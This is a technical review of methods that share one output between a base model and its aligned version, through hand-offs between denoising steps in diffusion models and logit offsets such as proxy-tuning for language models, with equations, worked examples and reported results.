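# Handing generation between a base model and its aligned version partway through

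## Base models, aligned models and how each builds an output step by step

A company that builds a language model or an image generator usually ends up with at least two versions of it. The first is the base model (many papers say "pretrained model"), which is trained only to imitate a huge collection of text or pictures. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and produce outputs that people prefer, resulting in the aligned model. Users interact with the aligned model, and the base model mostly goes unused. A small body of research uses both versions to produce a single answer or picture. One model generates some of the steps and the other generates the rest, or both contribute to every step.

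Here, "alignment" mostly means tuning a model to follow instructions and match human preferences. In AI safety, the term can have a broader meaning that covers everything a powerful system ends up pursuing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for text in the OpenAI paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They specify that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own hired labellers and researchers, rather than to human values at large.

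### Tokens and denoising steps

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A sampler draws a token from those probabilities and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes as

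$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_t p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$ (the user's prompt included) and $\theta$ for the network's weights. No hidden plan passes from one step to the next; the text so far determines the probabilities completely. That is what makes sharing possible. Give a second model the same unfinished text and it can produce the next token just as well as the first could, at least mechanically.

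Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add noise to pictures a little at a time until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse this process. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, typically for some tens of steps, removing part of the noise each time. Each step draws $x_{t-1}$ from $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$, where $c$ is the prompt and $t$ counts down from $T$ to 0. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as moving from coarse structure to fine detail, so the early steps settle roughly what is where and the late ones fill in texture.

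The sequence of steps that produces an output, whether text or an image, is its trajectory. In text generation, each token is fixed once written and all later tokens depend on it, whereas a denoising step revises the entire image.

### From base model to aligned model

A base model is pretrained to predict the next token in text from the internet and similar sources. Ouyang and colleagues point out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since both patterns appear on web pages.

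Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comes next. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict those responses, using the same next-token method. OpenAI's set for InstructGPT, the aligned version of GPT-3, had only about 13,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then brings in preferences. Labellers compare several outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each output $x$ a score $r(c,x)$, and the usual assumption is that people prefer output $x^w$ to output $x^l$ with probability $\sigma(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The language model finally trains to write outputs that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, skips the separate reward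 model. It raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, both measured against a frozen reference copy of the model, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right).$$

The two log-ratios do the work of reward scores, which is why people speak of an implicit reward.

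Both methods go after the same target. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, give it in a form that covers text and images together:

$$\max_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x \sim p_\theta(x \mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)\big).$$

The objective is to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the distance from the model where training began. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over outputs that the model in training produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new model puts its weight on outputs that were unlikely under the old one. A large $\beta$ keeps the new model close to the old one. The penalty is needed because the reward model only roughly approximates people's judgements. Optimising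 too hard for its score leads to reward over-optimisation, where the score rises without a matching gain in what people wanted. Liu and colleagues describe generated images that earn a high reward but have lower quality.

The penalty keeps the model close to the checkpoint where preference training started. People often describe that checkpoint as the base model, which is close enough for many purposes. For text, the checkpoint is usually the instruction-tuned model, one training stage after the base. For images, it can be the base model itself, as with Stable Diffusion 3, where a diffusion version of DPO was applied to the large base models.

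Aligned language models don't all go through the same training stages, so "the aligned model" can mean different things in different experiments. Of the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO. One variant of OLMo 3 skipped SFT. Developers often leave out preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

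### Why anyone would bring the base model back

The base model is used to recover qualities that alignment training seems to reduce, not because it writes better answers. OpenAI's labellers preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, its base model, about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

The clearest difference between base and aligned models is variety. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers per question and found that all ten amounted to the same answer on 28.5% of questions for the aligned Qwen3-14B, against 1.0% for its base. The effect was far smaller in some other model families. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the sameness is already latent in base models and that instruction tuning mostly brings it out. If they are right, the base model can add less variety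 than the raw difference suggests.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that base models should be calibrated, as a natural consequence of the pretraining objective, which later training no longer enforces. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six base models and their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, and it raised the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. In a family of models built on Mistral-7B, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) traces the loss of calibration to DPO and finds the instruction-tuned version still well calibrated. However, *Revisiting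 Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports better calibration after tuning for the Qwen3 family at every size tested, while two Qwen3 models are among the six whose calibration worsened in the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. Tuning seems to harm calibration in many cases, but the result evidently depends on how one measures confidence.

The argument from factual recall is weaker still. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counted questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, correcting for lucky guesses. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with spikes in questions on culture and general knowledge, alongside substantial gains in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues add that a lost answer may still be in the network but harder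 to draw out. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model with its aligned version. On PopQA, a test of factual questions, the base model scored 15.3 and the aligned model 31.2, though some of that gap probably reflects how badly a base model copes with a bare question. The base model was better at declining to answer when it should, scoring 62.9 against 44.4 on a test of abstention.

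*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) found that base models predicted human choices in bargaining, negotiation and similar games better than their aligned versions in 213 of 235 comparisons. For the opening round, however, the aligned versions were more often the better predictors in three of the four kinds of game.

All of this requires the base model, which is not always available. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that Qwen3-32B has no released base model.

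### Ways of sharing one output

In hard switching, only one of the two models produces each step. The handover point is the step at which generation passes from one model to the other, and an output may have one handover or hundreds. The router, which selects the model for the next step, can be a fixed rule ("change after step 10"), a test on the models' probabilities, or another trained model.

In blending, every step uses a weighted combination of both models' predictions. For text, this often means combining their logits as $(1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{base}} + \lambda\, z_{\text{aligned}}$ and then applying the softmax. For images, it means combining the two networks' estimates of how to denoise the picture.

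Suppose only three tokens are possible, and the base model gives them logits of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5. The first token then has a probability of 41%. The aligned model gives them logits of 4, 1 and 0, which raises the first token's probability to 94%. With hard switching, the probability is either 41% or 94%, depending on which model is generating. Averaging the two models' logits equally gives 3.0, 1.4 and 0.75, and the first token's probability is 76%.

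A logit offset is similar to blending but uses a third model. The method subtracts the untuned model's logits from the tuned model's to get the change that tuning made at this step, here +2.0, −0.8 and −1.5. It then adds that change to the logits of another base model, perhaps a much larger one. If the larger model's own logits were 1.0, 2.5 and 0.5, the second token would be the most likely and the first would have a probability of 16%. Adding the offset raises the first token's probability to 77%. The method needs models that share a vocabulary, or some way of matching one vocabulary to another.

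The schemes differ in which model goes first, what triggers a change of model, and how long each turn lasts. Feng and colleagues, for instance, have the aligned model generate the opening and closing stretches, use a small trained model to select which model generates each stretch in between, and fix each stretch at 50 tokens. BACo, which appears in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), can change model at every token. Blending replaces these three choices with a choice of weight, which may vary from step to step.

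### Continuing a draft that another model began

All of these schemes require a model to continue text that it might never have written itself. After a handover, the receiving model has to continue a partial output that it did not write. The problem is milder with blending, where the growing text is not quite what either model would have produced alone.

The trouble comes partly from the training objective, which averages over $x \sim p_\theta$, the outputs that the model itself writes during training. Reward training of this kind therefore shapes how an aligned model continues its own openings, and only indirectly affects how it continues a base model's. Format can also cause trouble. Aligned chat models are built to take input as a conversation with marked turns, so they may treat a fragment from elsewhere as a message to answer. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) has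 a tiny model on a device write the first words while a large one in the cloud finishes. It treats this confusion as its central problem, because without special instructions the large model would reply to the opening instead of continuing it.

Putting the base model's fragment inside the aligned model's own turn avoids that, but may make the aligned model less likely to judge it wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers twice, once as the user's message and once as the model's own, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, when the answer was in the model's turn, even though the researchers had supplied the answers in both cases.

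In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave 15 open models mathematics problems that all of them could solve reliably, then inserted a passage about a different problem into each model's reasoning. The models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average, ranging from 98.4% for one of the smallest models to 29.3% for a model twenty times its size. On problems the models could not solve alone, no model solved more than 10% even when given a correct start from a stronger model.

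The direction of the handover matters too. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched between a cheap and an expensive model partway through programming tasks. When the expensive model took over, it closed only 47% of the quality gap in one model family and 36% in the other. These figures rose to 64% and 84% when it kept the edited files but didn't see the cheap model's record of its work. When the cheap model took over, it did worse without the expensive model's record.

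These pairs differ in ability and the handovers come deep into long tasks, so the figures are at best a warning for a base model and its own aligned version, which have much more in common. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) finds that a model can often continue half-finished reasoning from another model in the same family. Base and aligned versions also largely agree on the next token, which supports the "superficial alignment" hypothesis that tuning mostly teaches style. Handovers should be easier still in image generation, because the receiving model gets a noisy picture, the kind of input it trained on, and can still revise all of it.

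## Switching models partway through image generation

The simplest way to generate an image with two models is to switch from one to the other once, at a step chosen in advance. Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) call this combined generation in *ImageReFL*. The base model turns pure noise into a rough picture, and then a version of the same model tuned on a reward finishes it.

If $\epsilon_{\theta_0}$ is the base model's estimate of the noise in the current picture $x_t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the tuned model's, combined generation uses

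$$\epsilon_{\text{combined}}(x_t,t,c)=\begin{cases}\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t,t,c), & t>T'\\ \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t,c), & t\le T'\end{cases}$$

Since $t$ counts down, setting $T'=30$ in a 40-step run gives the base model the first 10 steps and the tuned model the other 30. This is hard switching with one handover point and a router that depends only on the step number.

The base model runs first because an image's composition settles in the early steps and its detail in the later ones. A tuned model that tends to produce one composition therefore takes over too late to produce it. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, measured how early composition settles. At each step, they calculated the image that would result if the network kept its current noise estimate to the end, then compared it with the final image. SDXL, a widely used open text-to-image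 model, took about 30% of its steps to establish the overall structure.

### How reward tuning makes images alike

The tuned models in these experiments were trained with ReFL (reward feedback learning). During training, the model denoises an image from scratch but stops at a random step near the end, typically among the last 10 of 40, and predicts the clean image from there. A reward model then scores the prediction against the prompt. *OneReward* (2025) explains that stopping early works because partly denoised images from late steps already receive distinguishable scores. Since the reward model is a neural network, the training program can directly calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each weight of the image model to raise the score. The program calculates the gradient through the final step only, because going back through all 40 would take too much computation and memory.

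The loss is simply minus the reward, with no KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, show where that leads. The distribution that maximises the penalised objective is

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two pictures that are equally likely under the base model and whose rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta=0.1$, the better picture becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta=0.01$ it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single highest-scoring picture. Real training stops well short of that, but it pulls in that direction.

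Sorokin and colleagues observed this in Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), an older and smaller open model. They tuned it on HPSv2.1, a network that predicts which images people will prefer. As the score rose, faces became more alike across prompts, and the same spots of light kept appearing in the backgrounds. This is reward over-optimisation. The model had learned to add features that HPSv2.1 scores highly to almost every image.

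### Diversity gained and reward given up

The main tests used SD1.5 and SDXL, with 40 denoising steps, 400 prompts and five images per prompt. The switch between models came halfway through for SDXL and after 10 steps for SD1.5.

DINO diversity measures how much images generated from the same prompt differ. It is the average cosine distance between pairs of image vectors produced by DINO, an image-recognition network. Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the distribution of features in the generated images with that in 10,000 real photographs, and lower is better. It reflects both realism and variety, but not whether images match their prompts. CLIPScore rates how well an image matches its text. PickScore and ImageReward predict human preference, as HPSv2.1 does, but they were trained on different data, so they are a useful check for overfitting to HPSv2.1.

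The table also covers ImageReFL, a retrained model described below, and annealed importance guidance, which blends the two models' predictions at every step and shifts the weight from the base model to the tuned one as the image forms. HPSv2.1 was the training reward in every row.

| Method | Base / tuned steps | HPSv2.1 ↑ | PickScore ↑ | ImageReward ↑ | CLIPScore ↑ | DINO diversity ↑ | FID ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
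| SDXL: ReFL throughout | 0 / 40 | 39.3 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 31.96 | 0.153 | 45.3 |
| SDXL: combined generation | 20 / 20 | 37.0 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 33.69 | 0.232 | 29.0 |
| SDXL: annealed importance guidance | blended | 37.5 | 23.00 | 1.295 | 31.86 | 0.233 | 42.2 |
| SDXL: ImageReFL | 35 / 5 | 37.0 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 33.59 | 0.212 | 31.7 |
| SD1.5: ReFL throughout | 0 / 40 | 37.8 | 22.07 | 1.163 | 29.81 | 0.172 | 48.4 |
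| SD1.5: combined generation | 10 / 30 | 36.8 | 22.00 | 1.070 | 30.10 | 0.220 | 39.8 |
| SD1.5: annealed importance guidance | blended | 36.1 | 21.89 | 1.024 | 29.56 | 0.231 | 42.5 |
| SD1.5: ImageReFL | 30 / 10 | 37.0 | 22.05 | 1.178 | 30.37 | 0.220 | 39.9 |

On SDXL, giving the first half of the steps to the base model raised DINO diversity from 0.153 to 0.232 and cut FID from 45.3 to 29.0. The trained reward fell from 39.3 to 37.0, which Sorokin and colleagues attribute to overfitting in plain ReFL rather than to worse images. PickScore rose and ImageReward fell only slightly, which supports their explanation. The same argument is harder to make for SD1.5, where ImageReward dropped from 1.163 to 1.070, far more than its stated error of 0.018, so the switch probably did reduce quality somewhat. Models tuned on PickScore instead of HPSv2.1 behaved similarly. On SDXL, their diversity rose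 from 0.122 to 0.217 while the trained reward fell from 24.71 to 24.45.

Annealed importance guidance produced equally varied images on SDXL and kept slightly more of the trained reward, but it did much worse on FID and matched the prompts less well. On SD1.5, its images were more varied than those from combined generation but scored lower on all three preference measures. The comparison is a little uneven because Sorokin and colleagues ran annealed importance guidance at only one setting, chosen to match ImageReFL's diversity, but tried nine handover points on SD1.5. Across those nine, using the tuned model for more steps generally raised quality and reduced variety.

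The tables have no row for the base model alone, so they can't show what share of the lost diversity the switch restores or how much of the gain in reward it keeps.

### Training a model to take over late

Sorokin and colleagues report that an ordinary ReFL model has to run for at least 30 of the 40 denoising steps to produce high-quality images, even though ReFL's gradient passes only through the last stretch of denoising. Elsewhere they say at least half the steps, and their own SDXL runs used 20.

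Their likely explanation is that the same weights serve every step, so a change learned at the end of the trajectory also alters what the network does at the beginning. During training the tuned model generates the whole picture, and its altered early steps may already produce something close to what the reward model scores highly, leaving the last steps with little to do. When those last steps start from the base model's half-finished picture, they change it too little. This is a mild form of the difficulty of continuing another model's draft. Sorokin and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly, but they built a training method on it, and the method works roughly as the explanation implies.

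ImageReFL trains the model on openings that it did not produce. It takes a real photograph $x_0^{\text{real}}$ and adds noise up to an intermediate step $t'$:

$$x_{t'}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t'}}\;x_0^{\text{real}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t'}}\;\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_{t'}$ sets how much of the photograph remains. The model denoises from there, the reward model scores the result, and the gradient again passes through the final step only. The composition already comes from the photograph, so the model can raise its score only by improving how it finishes a picture. Training this way alone led to severe overfitting, so Sorokin and colleagues added the ordinary noise-prediction loss from pretraining and ran one standard ReFL update after every three updates of the new kind.

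With this training, 10 steps with the tuned model matched or beat 30 steps with ordinary ReFL. On SD1.5, ImageReFL had the same diversity as the plain switch and did slightly better on every quality measure. On SDXL, where it ran for only the last five steps, it scored higher on PickScore and ImageReward, but its images were less diverse (0.212 against 0.232). ImageReFL also trained for 40 passes through the data, compared with 20 for ordinary ReFL, which may explain part of its advantage.

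### Classifier-free guidance and the user study

Switching from the base model to a tuned one in these experiments also turns off classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. Sorokin and colleagues chose this arrangement because the base model does badly without guidance and the tuned models do best without it. But this means that "ReFL throughout" uses no guidance, while combined generation uses it for the first quarter or half of the run.

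Guidance usually improves the match to the prompt and makes images less varied. It therefore probably did not cause the gain in diversity, and may even have limited it. It could well account for some of the rise in CLIPScore on SDXL, from 31.96 to 33.69.

Kim, Simon and colleagues (2026) later ran the switch in *RefMix* with equal guidance on both models. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer model, with three other reward methods and used the base model for the first 0 to 10 of 40 steps. More base steps generally meant more diversity and less reward, so the trade-off doesn't depend on the mismatch in guidance. Because they used the base model for at most a quarter of the steps and didn't test ReFL, their experiment confirms the direction of the original result but provides little evidence of its size.

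There are no reported human ratings of the plain switch. Sorokin and colleagues ran a user study with 20 participants and 4,800 votes, but its reported results compare ordinary ReFL with the retrained ImageReFL. Participants compared rows of images and chose which was more varied, which matched the caption better and which was more attractive. ImageReFL won on variety in 68.5% to 77.3% of comparisons, depending on the base model and the reward. On attractiveness, it won 68.8% to 73.3% of comparisons in three of the four settings and 45.9% in the fourth, SD1.5 tuned on HPSv2.1. The evidence that plain switching keeps images attractive therefore comes only from automatic scores, and reward tuning is known to raise such scores without making images better.

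### Which denoising steps cause the damage

Other work from 2024 to 2026 supports the idea that variety depends on the earliest steps. Some of the clearest evidence comes from distilled models, which developers train to imitate a slower model in a handful of steps. Like preference tuning, distillation makes images more alike. Gandikota and Bau used the base SDXL for the first of four steps and a distilled version for the other three. FID fell from 15.52 to 10.79, below the full base model's 12.74, with no measurable loss of speed. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) reports that replacing the first of four steps with the slower model's own trajectory restores most of the lost diversity. A tiny trained correction to that step raised DINO diversity by 48.3% on the image model FLUX.1-dev, without running the slower model.

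Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, used reward tuning on a generator of celebrity faces, optimising for an aesthetic score and, separately, for how well or badly its images compress. They then started generation with the tuned model and switched to the base model at various points, the reverse of the order Sorokin and colleagues used. Even switching midway changed the finished faces little, because the tuned model had already determined the important features. Barceló and colleagues concluded that reward tuning over-optimises the early, noisy steps.

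Their remedy, hierarchical reward fine-tuning, also starts from noised images, and predates ImageReFL. It trains the model only from chosen intermediate steps onwards, leaving out the earliest ones. They measured variety with the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct kinds of image a sample contains. The score was 10.3 for the base model, 4.6 after standard reinforcement learning on the aesthetic reward, and 9.9 with the new method. However, the new method raised the aesthetic score only from 5.11 to 5.18, while standard training raised it to 5.55. A version that chose its starting steps automatically reached 5.41, with a Vendi score of 9.6. Both versions kept most of the variety, but the simpler one did so largely by learning less.

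The best steps to train also depended on the reward. Later starting points worked best for aesthetic quality, and noisier ones worked best for the two compression rewards. When the reward was for small file sizes, standard training raised the Vendi score above the base model's, so collapse, though common under reward tuning, is evidently not inevitable.

*Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues for leaving the earliest and latest steps of generation out of training. Reinforcement learning usually gives every step the same credit for the final image's reward. In the early steps, the image is so unstable that this credit is mostly noise. In the late steps, the reward has levelled off, and more training overfits small details. The paper's method, AdaScope, starts training when the predicted image's match to the prompt steadies and stops when the predicted reward steadies.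 On average, it trained from about step 5 to step 32. Adding AdaScope to a standard reinforcement learning method on SD1.5 cut the time needed to reach a PickScore of 22 from 13.2 hours to 5.4. At that same score, a measure of visual difference between images rose from 0.624 to 0.679.

Barceló and colleagues attribute the similarity between images to the early steps, and Yan and colleagues attribute reward hacking to the late ones. Both may be right, since repeated composition and overworked detail are different faults. AdaScope's main comparisons omit the early and late steps together, so they can't show which omission increased variety. The claim that late steps have little reward left to gain doesn't always hold, because ImageReFL gets a high reward from the last 5 or 10 steps alone. Late gains probably level off when the same tuned model has already gained most of the reward earlier in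 the run.

### Starting with the tuned model

Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) found the reverse order better for their purpose in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*. They generate many images with the base model, score the finished images and keep the best. They then train a model on partly denoised versions of those images. The trained model starts each new image and the base model finishes it.

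They give a mathematical reason for stopping partway. A very noisy picture is a poor predictor of the reward its final version will earn, so it gives an uncertain training signal. But denoising is also simpler at high noise, and so easier to learn. The best stopping point balances these two effects. On Stable Diffusion 2, the best split gave the tuned model the first three quarters of the steps and the base model the last quarter. This split scored 71.9 for matching the prompt, compared with 70.5 for a model tuned and used throughout and 66.9 for the base model. In another test, using the base model for the early steps and the tuned model for the late ones did significantly worse.

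This is consistent with combined generation because the goals differ. Anil and colleagues rewarded images for showing what the prompt asked for. That depends heavily on which objects appear and where, so a tuned model needs to control the early steps to help. Sorokin and colleagues wanted to keep early choices varied while improving how the result looked. Anil and colleagues didn't measure variety among images of the same prompt, but the face experiments suggest that a tuned model can reduce it most by going first.

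### Switching during training as well

Liu, Li and colleagues criticise combined generation and similar methods as hand-tuned fixes that don't repair the collapse in the model itself. The criticism has some merit, since the tuned model stays as narrow as before and someone has to find a good handover point for each model. Their alternative, DRIFT, works during training. It adds random noise to the prompt, most strongly in the early steps, and rewards images for differing from others in their group. It also trains on groups of similar images, which leaves out extreme rewards. On SD1.5, tuned for PickScore, the average perceptual distance between images was 0.748 for the base model, 0.380 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.570 with DRIFT, which also earned a higher reward. DRIFT therefore restored only about half of the lost variety, and Liu, Li and colleagues didn't compare it with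 combined generation.

Kim and colleagues switch models during training to counter a feedback loop. A model that learns from its own images can't learn from a composition it no longer produces. If a composition has probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once among $N$ images is $1-(1-p)^N$. They train on 24 images per prompt, so a composition with a probability of 1% would be absent from about four groups in five, and would tend to become even rarer. In RefMix, the original model therefore runs roughly the first tenth of the steps for 18 of the 24 images, and the current model runs the rest.

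The base model normally takes the same early steps when the trained model is in use. With one of the tuning methods, RefMix images were 12% to 44% more diverse than those from ordinary training at the same reward level, across three tasks. Kim and colleagues credit the wider range of training images, but the trained model still seems to need the base model's early steps at generation time. In their tests without those steps, RefMix images were less diverse than those from ordinary training on all three tasks. On a task that rewards legible text, diversity was 0.102 with ordinary training, 0.114 with RefMix and the base steps, and 0.069 with RefMix alone.

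## Proxy-tuning: adding a small model's alignment to a large base model

The image schemes combine a base model with its own tuned version, so someone must first tune a model of that size. This is expensive for a very large language model, and outsiders can't do it when the owner keeps the weights private. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tune a small model instead. They measure how tuning changed the small model's predictions and add that change to a large base model's predictions as it generates text.

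At every step, three models read the same text: the large base model, the small tuned model, and the small base model that the tuned one came from. Their logits combine as

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\operatorname{softmax}\big[z_{\text{large base}}+z_{\text{small tuned}}-z_{\text{small base}}\big].$$

The last two terms are the logit offset. The method needs a shared vocabulary and access to the large model's logits, which the model's owner has to reveal.

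If the large base model gives three tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the offset is −1, +1 and 0, the probabilities change from about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If tuning had not changed the small model, the offset would be zero and the large model's probabilities would stay the same, however poor the small model was.

Every token depends on all three models, so proxy-tuning has no handover point and no router.

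Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the same rule takes the large model's probability for each token, multiplies it by the ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small base model's, and rescales the results to add up to one. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, developed this version at about the same time and called it emulated fine-tuning. They illustrate it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model is likely to answer with a place, but not reliably the right one. The large base model gives the right place a high probability, but is about as likely to continue with the year. The ratio between the two small models raises the probability of places relative to years, and the large model's own probabilities make the right place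 the most likely answer.

### Why one model's offset can work on another

As with the reward-tuned image models, the best possible solution to the preference-tuning objective is the starting model's distribution multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by a constant $Z(c)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}=\frac{r(c,x)}{\beta}-\log Z(c).$$

The left side depends only on the two models' probabilities, so anyone who has both models can calculate the reward, up to its scale and the constant, without seeing the reward model. The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. Direct preference optimisation trains a model through this same implicit reward, whereas here the reward is calculated from models that are already trained.

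Now imagine tuning the large base model $p_L$ on the same reward with the same $\beta$. Its best solution would be proportional to $p_L\exp(r/\beta)$. If $p_S$ is the small base model and $p_S^{+}$ its tuned version, replacing the reward with the small pair's ratio gives

$$p_L(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big)\;\propto\;p_L(x\mid c)\,\frac{p_S^{+}(x\mid c)}{p_S(x\mid c)}.$$

This is the rule for proxy-tuning, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

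Mitchell and colleagues point out that the argument covers any tuned model, including one that never went through reinforcement learning, because one can always define a reward as $\beta$ times the log-ratio. For the small model, the formula is therefore true by definition. The ratio matches the reward that developers actually trained on only if training reached its optimum, and *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) explicitly does not assume that a finite training run does so. For a typical chat model, the ratio also includes the effect of the instruction tuning that came before any preference training.

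The scale of the reward can't be recovered either. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, note that the two models determine only $r/\beta$, not $r$ and $\beta$ separately. Plain proxy-tuning keeps the strength of the small model's tuning, and weighting the offset changes it.

### Where the transfer can go wrong

The argument assumes that the small model's reward suits the large model. A reward for answering politely probably suits both. But tuning may also teach a small model to work around its own particular weaknesses, for example by avoiding methods it can't carry out.

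Sampling exactly from the whole-answer formula would require summing over every possible answer, which is impossible in practice, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale the probabilities at each token instead. This would be exact if the large and small base models were identical, but otherwise it leaves out how good the rest of the large model's answer is likely to be.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give the relation for single tokens. At the optimum,

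$$\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}=r_t+V(x_{\le t})-V(x_{<t}),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for this token alone and $V$ is the value that the model can expect from the rest of the answer. People usually judge only finished answers, so one can take $r_t$ to be zero until the end. The offset on an early token is then a change in the forecast, and the forecast is for the small model.

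A made-up example shows how this can mislead. A mathematics problem can be solved by a long method or a shortcut. Both models get the long method right half the time. With the shortcut, the small model is right 10% of the time and the large model 90%. The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta=1$. Ideal tuning multiplies the probability of each opening by the average of $\exp(r)$ over its possible continuations, then rescales. For the small model, that average is 1.86 for the long method and 1.17 for the shortcut, so tuning shifts the odds towards the long method by a factor of 1.6. The offset applies the same shift to the large model, whereas tuning the large model directly would have shifted its odds towards the shortcut by a factor of 1.4.

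One remedy is "consistent proxy tuning" (*CPT*, 2024), which includes the large model's logits in the formula while training the small model, so the small model learns whatever correction the combined logits need. It beat ordinary proxy-tuning in tests that included image classifiers. But *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) argues that this kind of training has to query the large model constantly, which is expensive when each query goes through a paid service.

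Very unlikely tokens can also cause trouble, because dividing by a near-zero probability from the small base model can make a token far too likely. Mitchell and colleagues tried applying the correction only to the small tuned model's most likely tokens. When those tokens covered 95% of the probability, factual errors fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but tighter limits raised them to about 0.35. Applying the correction to every token therefore seems to do little harm.

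### Separating the scale of pretraining from the scale of tuning

Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what each stage of training contributes. Developers normally pretrain and tune a model at one size, which makes the two contributions hard to tell apart. Emulated fine-tuning can mix sizes, either by adding a small pair's offset to a large base model ("up-scaling") or by adding a large pair's offset to a small base model ("down-scaling"). With Llama-2, Meta's 2023 family of open models, up-scaling added an offset from the 7B models to the 70-billion-parameter (70B) base model, and down-scaling added an offset from the 70B models to the 7B base model.

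They ran both on three model families, using 256 everyday assistant requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 checked the answers for factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied. They then scaled the results so that 0 is the small tuned model's score and 1 is the large tuned model's.

Up-scaling achieved nearly 70% of the possible gain in factual accuracy and a smaller gain in helpfulness. Down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness. These results fit the idea that a model gets its facts from pretraining and its way of answering from tuning, though scale matters at both stages. A large model evidently learns something from tuning that a small one does not.

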